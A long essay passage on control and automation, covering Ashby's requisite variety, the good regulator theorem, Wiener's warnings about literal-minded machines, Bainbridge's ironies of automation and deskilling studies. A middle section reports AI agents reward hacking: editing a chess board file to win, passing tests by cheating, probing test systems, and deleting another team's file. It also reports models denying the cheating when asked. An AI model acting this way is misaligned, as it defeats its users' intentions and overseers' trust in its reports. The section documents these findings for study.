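Even a controller with perfect information will fail if it has too few ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and leading theorist of cybernetics, stated this as a theorem. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) describes a game between a disturbance and a regulator, which is whatever is meant to keep the outcome steady. The disturbance first chooses a row of a table. The regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome.

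Suppose twelve different faults can heat a tank by between 1 and 12 degrees, and the operator has three cooling settings, which remove 1, 5 or 9 degrees. The table shows how far the tank ends up from the right temperature, with the operator's best choice in bold.

| Heating from the fault | Remove 1° | Remove 5° | Remove 9° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | **0** | −4 | −8 |
| 2° | **+1** | −3 | −7 |
| 3° | **+2** | −2 | −6 |
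| 4° | **+3** | −1 | −5 |
| 5° | +4 | **0** | −4 |
| 6° | +5 | **+1** | −3 |
| 7° | +6 | **+2** | −2 |
| 8° | +7 | **+3** | −1 |
| 9° | +8 | +4 | **0** |
| 10° | +9 | +5 | **+1** |
| 11° | +10 | +6 | **+2** |
| 12° | +11 | +7 | **+3** |

The best the operator can do is limit the outcomes to four, from 0 to 3 degrees too hot. No number appears twice in the same column, so with three columns each number appears at most three times in the table. The operator must choose one cell in each of the twelve rows, and at most three of those cells can hold the same number, so there must be at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, there are at least r/c outcomes.

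This is the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. Ashby usually measured it in logarithms, which turn division into subtraction, so the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses. The operator would need twelve settings to hold the tank at exactly the right temperature, but only three if anything up to 3 degrees too hot is acceptable.

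The r/c floor applies only if no outcome appears twice in a column. If the tank is so well insulated that the faults come in pairs with the same effect, the operator has only six different effects to correct, and three settings can reduce the outcomes to two. *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a separate term for this buffering to the formula. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell stops all sorts of blows without any skill, with a fencer who has no armour and needs a parry for each attack. Designers can sometimes reduce the skill an operator needs by adding passive protection such as insulation.

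Ashby pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a fact about how numbers can fit into a table, so no new invention can overturn it. In practice, it is hard to know which disturbances to list. The SEC criticised Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier incidents. In October 2011, for instance, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate price quotes. Knight made changes to stop that from happening again, which in Ashby's terms added responses for a disturbance it had already met, but it did not ask whether other systems could also send out faulty orders.

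The law also connects the number of responses with the supply of information. A regulator that can't tell two faults apart can't respond to them differently, so Ashby concluded that its capacity as a communication channel limits how much it can regulate. In one of his exercises, a general faces an enemy with ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.) The general has ten signallers, who each receive 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day. At two bits a letter, together they receive 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million needed for complete regulation. The general can dictate even less, about 360,000 bits in a twelve-hour day.

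Armies still manage with one general, because the general doesn't have to counter every manoeuvre personally. Ashby's account also allows for this, because if a regulator can achieve any outcome despite disturbances, someone else can control the result completely just by choosing its target. A person with a good thermostat, for example, only has to set the temperature, and the thermostat adjusts the heating as the weather changes.

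### Whether a good regulator needs a model

Ashby later argued that good regulation requires a model as well as enough responses. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) begins by distinguishing error-controlled regulators, which correct errors after they occur, from cause-controlled regulators, which gain time by responding to the disturbance itself. Cows use both methods. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the body produce more heat. But when icy air blows over the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. At Knight, reading the e-mails before the market opened would have been cause control, whereas watching the positions grow was error control.

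To act on a cause, a regulator needs some connection between the cause and the right response, and a model provides it. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy here measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. Their theorem states that in the simplest optimal regulator, each state of the regulated system determines a single response.

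The proof starts by supposing that in one state the regulator sometimes produces a response that leads to one outcome, and sometimes a response that leads to another. Its designer could make the more common outcome happen more often. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The designer can keep one of them and drop the rest without loss, which leaves one response for each state. Conant and Ashby call this assignment of responses to states a model.

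This is much less than their title implies. A card that lists twelve faults with a response beside each would count as a model, and so would a rule that gives the same response in every state, if that worked best. Neither needs to explain why the tank heats up. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, since a broken boiler that leaves a house at a constant 5 degrees produces no entropy. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex. The paper has still been influential. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports more than 1,700 citations and notes the debate over whether the paper proves what its title claims.

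Several writers have tried to repair the theorem. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) observed that many simple artificial agents perform tasks with no apparent model. They define a good regulator as one that, given a suitable starting point, can keep itself and its environment within an acceptable range indefinitely, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently as its sensors receive new information. This result needs very few assumptions, but the model now depends partly on the observer's interpretation, and it may be trivial.

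Another repair yields a stronger kind of model under narrower conditions. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) argues that an information bottleneck can force a regulator to build a model internally. Suppose a regulator must compress its observations into a small memory before it learns which of many tasks it will face. It can't store a ready-made response for every task, but it has to keep anything that might matter later. The most compact way to do this is to store a summary of the system's probable state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original result to cases where the outcomes are partly random.

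The bottleneck argument fits some operators better than others. People who always answer the same alarm by closing the same valve can work from a list. A supervisor who may have to take over at any moment, for a task nobody can specify in advance, comes much closer to needing a model. This is only an analogy, because the theorem is about optimal regulators and people are not optimal. But the Knight staff who removed the good code from seven servers had the wrong picture of which program was running where, and a list of standard fixes would probably not have helped them.

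### How much of the work remains for the operator

It is tempting to conclude from Ashby's law that a more complicated system needs a more capable operator. The law does not support this, because it applies to the regulator as a whole, and the regulator can be a person and a machine together. Suppose that there are r possible disturbances, that the machine has m responses and the operator has h, and that every combination of the two counts as a distinct response. If they can tolerate o different outcomes, the law requires that

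h ≥ r / (m × o)

With twelve faults, one acceptable outcome and a machine with three responses, the operator needs at least four responses. If engineers give the machine twelve, the operator needs only one and can do the same thing whatever happens. The law alone therefore suggests that better automation leaves people with less to do. The good regulator theorem has the same limitation, because the model it requires may be in the machine.

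The operator's share could grow if automation leads people to take on more ambitious tasks. If the owners of the tank use their new controller to run a plant with 240 possible faults, and the controller still has only twelve responses, the operator now needs at least twenty. Wiener had something like this in mind in 1959, when he said that automation would let planners do things they would never have thought of before. But this depends on what people choose to do with machines, and an owner who keeps the old tank gets the benefit of the controller without the extra demand on the operator.

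A second possibility is that the operator has to replace the machine when it fails. The operator of the original tank then needs all twelve responses, just as before automation. On an ordinary day the operator has almost nothing to do, but still needs as much skill as before, and more if the job also requires understanding the machine. The number of responses is a poor guide to their difficulty, though, since four obscure faults may take more skill to diagnose than twelve obvious ones.

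Wiener's argument relies most on a third premise, that people must recognise when the machine is wrong. Pressing a stop button takes almost no variety, since the only options are to press it or not, but deciding when to press it can take a great deal of knowledge. The person needs information about the fault that doesn't come from the machine and arrives in time to be useful, and some idea of which response would suit the fault. Bainbridge saw a difficulty here, because a machine is often installed to do the job faster or better than the person who is supposed to check it.

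But checking can also be much easier than doing. Someone who couldn't choose the right cooling setting for any of the twelve faults can still read a thermometer and shut the plant down if it gets too hot. At Knight, a program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the fault without any knowledge of Power Peg. The operator's task becomes harder when no such test is available or the result comes too late, as in Wiener's bottle factory. People then have to judge the machine's decisions before they can see the consequences, which requires understanding both the machine and the process it controls.

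## Stating the purpose before the machine starts

People seldom know everything they want from a job before they start it. A couple furnishing a room might buy the table first, find that it blocks the window, and only then discover how much they care about the light. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener called this habit of planning only partway "tentative foresight".

If nobody can inspect a machine until it has finished, its designers have to state the whole purpose, with every condition that matters, before it starts. That takes nearly complete foresight. Wiener thought the danger was most serious when the process is indirect and nobody can tell how well it has worked until the end. The stakes are lower with a toaster, which also runs without supervision, because a bad setting ruins only a slice of bread.

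### Literal-minded wishes

Wiener illustrated the problem with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A soldier brings back from India a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. His friend takes it and wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where the friend's son works comes to say that the machinery has killed the son. The company offers the parents £200 without admitting responsibility. The parents wish their son back, and something knocks at the door. They use the third wish to send it away.

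The father got exactly what he asked for. He never said he wanted his son to stay alive, and nobody would think to say so to a friend who offered to lend them £200. Wiener expected automation, and especially machines that learn, to follow instructions just as literally. A machine programmed to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory. In the *Science* article, Wiener warned owners to be sure they gave such a machine the purpose they really desired and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

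The parents had three wishes, which gave them two chances to correct the first. These didn't help, because each wish came true all at once and the first had already killed their son. Repeated attempts are useful only if people can still correct early mistakes.

Wiener doubted that people could put every purpose into words. A good translation, for example, gives its readers the same impression the original gave its own, but he saw no prospect of linguists turning this into formal rules. He suggested a partial test, in which one machine translates a text from English into Danish, an independent machine translates it back, and a reader compares the result with the original. He rightly called this test necessary but not sufficient, since two machines that copied the English unchanged would pass it.

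Wiener preferred to have an expert translator teach the machine through exercises, as a teacher instructs a pupil. The expert can recognise a good translation without defining one beforehand. Wiener himself had therefore described a method that doesn't require complete foresight, although it does require someone skilled enough to judge the results.

### The bottle factory in figures

Wiener described an automatic bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt. He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the factory can make a million bottles a month at 10 cents each, and customers buy 600,000 a month at 15 cents. Storage costs 1 cent for each bottle left at the end of a month. After six months the customers switch to a new design, which makes any remaining bottles worthless.

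| Over six months | "Maximum output", nobody looks | "Maximum output", monthly check | "Make what sells" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles made | 6.0 million | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |
| Bottles sold | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |
| Sales | $540,000 | $540,000 | $540,000 |
| Production cost | $600,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Storage cost | $84,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Profit or loss | −$144,000 | +$176,000 | +$180,000 |

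If nobody checks the stock, it grows by 400,000 bottles a month, and the owner ends up with 2.4 million that no one will buy. An owner who checks monthly finds the first 400,000 after a month, makes only 200,000 in the second month while selling off the surplus, and then matches output to sales. The bad order then costs $4,000 instead of $324,000. The owner never had to forecast demand or think of a better order in advance.

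The first check could come later than this and still save all the bottles. After *k* months of maximum output, the surplus is 400,000*k* bottles, and customers will buy another 600,000(6 − *k*) before they switch. The two are equal when *k* is 3.6. Until then, the owner can stop the line and still sell everything in the warehouse, but after that some bottles will go to waste.

What the owner checks also matters. The production figures would show exactly a million bottles every month. If the accountant valued unsold bottles at what they cost to make, the accounts would show a profit of $26,000 in the first month and still $6,000 in the sixth. The loss would appear only when someone wrote off the stock.

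An engineer could build the check into the machine by ordering it to fill the warehouse to 100,000 bottles and then make only enough to replace what sells. Like a thermostat, the machine would adjust to changes in demand that nobody had forecast. It would still make the old bottle until customers switched, but the mistake would waste at most 100,000 bottles, or $10,000 of production. An order with a limit needs less foresight than "maximum output" because a mistake does less damage.

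### Why fail-safe devices are not enough

Wiener thought that fail-safe devices, such as his example of a pump that empties itself instead of exploding, were legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understand. He thought they had very little value against dangers that nobody has recognised, which he wrote "do not bear a label on their face".

An engineer can make a furnace cut off its own fuel when it overheats, but that would not help the bottle factory, where every furnace works properly and the owner goes broke because the bottles don't sell. A limit on unsold stock would prevent the loss, but only someone who had already thought of that danger would install one.

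Wiener's objection is weaker against limits that work whatever the cause of the trouble. If the order to the factory expired every month unless the owner renewed it, nobody would need to have foreseen a glut of bottles. The owner would only have to notice it before renewing. A cap on total losses, which Knight Capital lacked for the firm as a whole, also works without anyone predicting the cause. Someone still has to choose the right measure, though. A cap on losses would not have stopped the bottle factory if the accounts counted unsold bottles as assets.

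### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers. Wiener cited such programs as evidence that machines can escape their makers' complete control, since after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat their programmers. Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960.

Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or follow from these by the programmer's rules. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the main passage but omits the words "Wiener, to the contrary", which Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* includes. The Freethink article also reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which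 IBM's experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over the world.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear that machines will develop purposes of their own, which Wiener had encouraged by taking Samuel Butler's predictions seriously. But it doesn't address the bottle factory example. That machine has no will and does only what its owner told it to do, which is why the owner goes bankrupt. Samuel's phrase "as specified in advance" describes what Wiener considered difficult. People who set rules also don't automatically know what will follow from them. The programmers of the checkers machines chose which features of a position to count, but Wiener reported that the tactics could still be quite unforeseen.

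Samuel therefore shifts the burden to whoever writes the instructions, where Wiener had already placed much of it. Samuel (1981) came close to admitting this in comments he prepared for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an earlier paper of Wiener's. He quoted Wiener's remark that the dangers of machines embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and called the conclusion still valid. Unlike Wiener, he found it reassuring that the failings were human. He thought Wiener's later fears had proved largely unjustified, and in one draft he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

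Modern AI makes it harder to say what anyone has specified. Developers choose a measure of success, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes image models that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. In another case, OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a nerdy persona and built an automatic grader to encourage it. The grader gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several models became fixated on them. This fixation came from what OpenAI had put in, as Samuel would have insisted, but no programmer had intended it.

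### AI systems that meet the letter of a task

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores well by a route its designers did not intend. One much-discussed example comes close to Wiener's machine that plays only for victory, though Wiener expected such a machine to win within the rules. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for it. The model never won by ordinary play, but it hacked the game's environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board.

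That model is now old, but newer ones also cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat on ordinary work. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent.

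*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It had freed the space, much as the father in Jacobs's story had received his £200. The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but sampling error can't explain a gap between 1 and 60 per cent.

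How people define success also matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the instructions said work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Like "maximum output", the instruction used an easy measure in place of what its author wanted.

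Stating the purpose more fully is the obvious remedy, with mixed results. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried several wordings, which Rogero reproduces. The model cheated 80 per cent of the time with the original prompt, and asking it not to cheat made no difference. When asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it cheated 95 per cent of the time. When given a long explanation that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease, it still cheated 70 per cent of the time.

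Explicit prohibitions worked better in a larger study by the security firm Dreadnode. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compared three prompts on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models prohibitions sometimes increased cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers online towards probing the test system itself. A list of prohibitions has some of the weakness that Wiener saw in fail-safe devices, because whoever writes it has to think of the loopholes first.

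### When the machine can guess what people mean

Wiener thought the brain's main advantage over the computer was its ability to work with vague ideas. Language models have removed much of that advantage. If someone prompts a current model to plan for "maximum output" at a bottle factory, the reply may well include a question about demand, which Wiener's machine could never have produced. The user then needs to foresee less, because the model can supply many of the conditions that people leave out.

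The cheating results don't contradict this. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the models showed awareness that their behaviour went against users' intentions, and disavowed cheating when asked about it. Unlike the paw in Jacobs's story, which granted a wish without regard to its meaning, these models could describe the intended task and still did something else. Wording the request more carefully does little about that. Developers choose what training rewards, so the remedy lies mostly with them, and some of the burden Wiener described has moved from the machine's users to the people who train it.

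Gray Swan's lowest figures suggest that developers can carry much of this burden. An agent that cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred, on ordinary tasks with loopholes available, is respecting many limits that its users might never think to state. The figures are only indirect evidence of how well the agent understands people, because a test for cheating would not count honest misreadings of a request.

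Guessing at intentions also causes errors. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness is the largest category, at 43.4 per cent of complaints, compared with 6.0 per cent for reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and satisfied users rarely post, so the collection can't show how common either problem is. But it does suggest that users today may have more trouble with agents that go beyond their instructions than with agents that follow them too literally.

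## The tasks automation leaves to people, and the loss of practised skill

Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner even though nothing in it breaks. Bainbridge was concerned with machines that have the right instructions but sometimes fail and leave an operator to do their work. She argued in 1983 that automating most of a job can make the rest harder, because the operator keeps the tasks nobody knew how to automate and loses the practice that made them manageable.

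After a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, investigators blamed operators' errors, among other things. Barry Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, recalls that managers, designers and regulators then called for systems without human operators, in the hope of eliminating human error (Strauch, 2017). His review, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, borrows Bainbridge's title.

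### What designers leave behind

Bainbridge pointed out that designers make mistakes too, which can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. She admitted that people who had figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Designers also can't automate a task they can't specify, so they leave it to the operator, who may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.

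In a paint factory, an engineer can easily write rules for holding a temperature or mixing ingredients in fixed proportions. Rules for restarting after a power cut with half a batch in the pipes, or for deciding which of two gauges to believe, are harder to write. Someone who ran the whole process by hand would learn how the plant normally behaves from doing the easy tasks all day, and this would help with the hard ones. Bainbridge concluded that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts.

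Most of the work left to people is either watching the automation or stepping in when it goes wrong. Bainbridge doubted that people can watch well for rare faults, but her argument about skill would hold even if they could, because an operator who notices a fault immediately still has to know what to do about it.

### How operators lose skill

Manual skill fades without use. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators did this smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced ones made the process swing above and below the target. She thought that lack of practice particularly harms the fine control of gain and timing, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one.

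Suppose a tank takes five minutes to respond to its heating valve. A practised operator who wants the tank ten degrees hotter opens the valve by the right amount and closes it at the right moment, without waiting to see the result. This is open-loop control, and it works because the operator knows how the tank responds. An operator who is out of practice opens the valve, waits five minutes to see what happens, and tries again. Relying on this delayed feedback creates a risk of overshooting the target temperature.

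An operator who is out of practice also finds it harder to interpret the results. If the temperature climbs too far, they must work out whether the tank has a fault or they misjudged the valve. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong with the process, so correcting their own mistakes adds work at a bad time. Bainbridge argued that the job then calls for more skill and a lighter workload than usual, whereas lack of practice leaves the operator with less skill and more to do.

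Knowledge of the process also fades. Operators who meet an unfamiliar fault have to work out a response from what they know about how the plant behaves, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passes an exam in and then ignores. She added that people gain this sort of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. Operators who are taught it in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand much of it or remember it for long.

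Finally, an operator needs a picture of what the plant is doing now. People who control a process by hand remember conclusions they have already drawn, such as that a tank will need attention in twenty minutes, rather than a list of readings. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Even a highly skilled operator who has been doing paperwork all morning has to catch up before making a well-informed decision.

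The operator is still responsible and still needs to be competent, even when the workload is low, but the job no longer provides a way to acquire or maintain that competence. Bainbridge called this one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

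She didn't think automation always makes operators miserable, though. A preliminary Dutch study she cited found less stress and better health among operators whose process was highly controllable, whether they controlled it by hand or through adequate automatic equipment.

### The first generation of supervisors

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from earlier manual work. If the owners of a plant with 30 operators automate it today and one operator retires each year, 20 people who once ran it by hand will still be there in ten years, and none in thirty.

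In the early years, the person who takes over after a failure has probably done the job before. The plant will have a good record because of this old skill as well as the new machinery, and its managers may conclude that automation with a human backup is safe. But the skill is disappearing, because the former manual operators get rusty and their successors never learn the job. Eventually nobody on the staff can teach it from experience.

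As automation becomes more reliable, operators get less practice at handling its failures. Suppose five crews share the shifts and the automation fails once a month. Each crew then deals with two or three failures a year, which keeps it in practice. If the automation fails only once every ten years, each crew can expect one failure in fifty years, which is longer than a career. Training would then have to provide all the experience that crews at the old plant got on the job. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

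She was right to say "may", because her conclusion depends on owners expecting a person to take over. A plant that can shut itself down cheaply and safely doesn't need operators who can run it by hand.

### Bainbridge and the two Wieners

The "Wiener" whom Bainbridge cites is Earl L. Wiener, an aviation researcher, not Norbert. In 1980 Earl Wiener and R. E. Curry published a paper on the promises and problems of cockpit automation. According to Strauch, they had already asked whether pilots would keep their skills, and had raised more specific worries such as false alarms and wrongly entered data. Bainbridge's references include nothing by Norbert Wiener, so she seems to have reached a related conclusion independently.

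Norbert Wiener argued that a machine does exactly what its owners told it to do, and may act so fast that they discover too late that they wanted something else. Bainbridge argued that even when a machine does what its owners want, dividing the tasks this way leaves the operator out of practice by the time it fails.

Wiener placed the heaviest demand on designers and owners before the machine starts, while Bainbridge placed it on an operator who may have to step in years later. A slower machine would help the owner notice a bad order and give the operator more time to think, but it would not bring back a skill the operator had forgotten.

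Her argument is easier to test than his, because researchers can measure whether people do a task worse after a machine has been doing it for them.

### Airline pilots without their computers

Before cockpits were highly automated, researchers had already studied how pilots forget. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but became significantly worse at mental work, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

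*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who flew regularly with automation. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator at NASA with and without various automatic systems. A second pilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice. The researchers counted errors such as straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

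The pilots mostly flew well by hand, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) off. On arrival, out of 48 speed assignments in each condition, they missed 4 with the autopilot, 11 by hand with the flight director, and 7 by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant, but a study of 16 pilots could easily fail to detect a moderate decline. The pilots struggled more when they had to abandon an approach and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two manual conditions.

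Navigation went much worse. Without the flight management computer, which follows a programmed route, the pilots had to find their way by radio beacons. All had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment, but seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the published minimum height. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. The trouble came mainly from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, rather than from forgetting how to use the equipment.

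The pilots also had difficulty diagnosing faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings. All 16 noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 checked it against the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, all but one slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better.

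These results support Bainbridge's claim about knowledge more than her claim about manual control. But her evidence on manual control came from process plants, where operators may have to learn the timing of slow and unusual equipment. Findings from plants may therefore not apply to aircraft, or the reverse.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and no earlier test of the same pilots. It shows that these pilots navigated badly without the computer, but not how well they used to navigate. It also made the task harder than it is on most real flights by removing the warnings and the second pilot's advice.

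Casner and colleagues thought that pilots might preserve these skills by closely following what the computer does. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits the idea that inattention lets skills decay, but easily distracted pilots might also navigate worse regardless of the equipment they had used before.

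### Doctors after AI enters the examination room

Researchers can easily measure skill in colonoscopy because doctors record what they find. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor looks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked how well doctors who use these systems do when they work without them.

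The study covered four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. Its 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They performed 795 examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Their detection rate in these examinations fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points).

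The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but the decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Workload is harder to rule out, since busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. The second figure also leaves out the first 100 at each centre after AI arrived.

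Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Doctors who had got used to seeing a mark around each growth might just have searched less hard without the marks. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

Budzyń and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If both figures are right, a clinic would gain overall if it used AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. This calculation may overstate the benefit of AI, because some of the trials could have compared it with doctors whose unassisted detection had already declined from using it.

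The closest study to a replication found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the lining of the bowel, including adenomas.

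| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did better with AI but returned to about their earlier level once they worked without it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to learn something lasting from the AI, but found no sign that they did. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed.

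The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian count excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would not show a tendency to overlook the smallest ones. The doctors in Norway also stopped using AI altogether, whereas those in Poland still used it on some days and not others. In Norway, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their earlier odds, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The intervals overlap, so a modest decline in both countries is possible.

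Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes the result for that group less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, which covered 19 doctors over one winter. There is therefore little direct evidence that AI is eroding doctors' skills in general.

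### Programmers who never learned the skill

The pilots and doctors already had the skill. Bainbridge also worried about later generations, who start work after the machine has arrived, and an experiment in software looked at people in that position. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied developers who were learning Trio, a library, or collection of ready-made code, for the programming language Python. Anthropic, the AI company that published the research, describes the participants as 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio.

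Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned the engineers to write two features with or without an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an AI's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

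Results varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| What the participant did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
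| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked the AI about concepts scored nearly as well as those who worked without it. But participants chose their own approach, so those who were keener or more able may have asked better questions. The groups, of two to seven people, were also too small to rank the methods with confidence.

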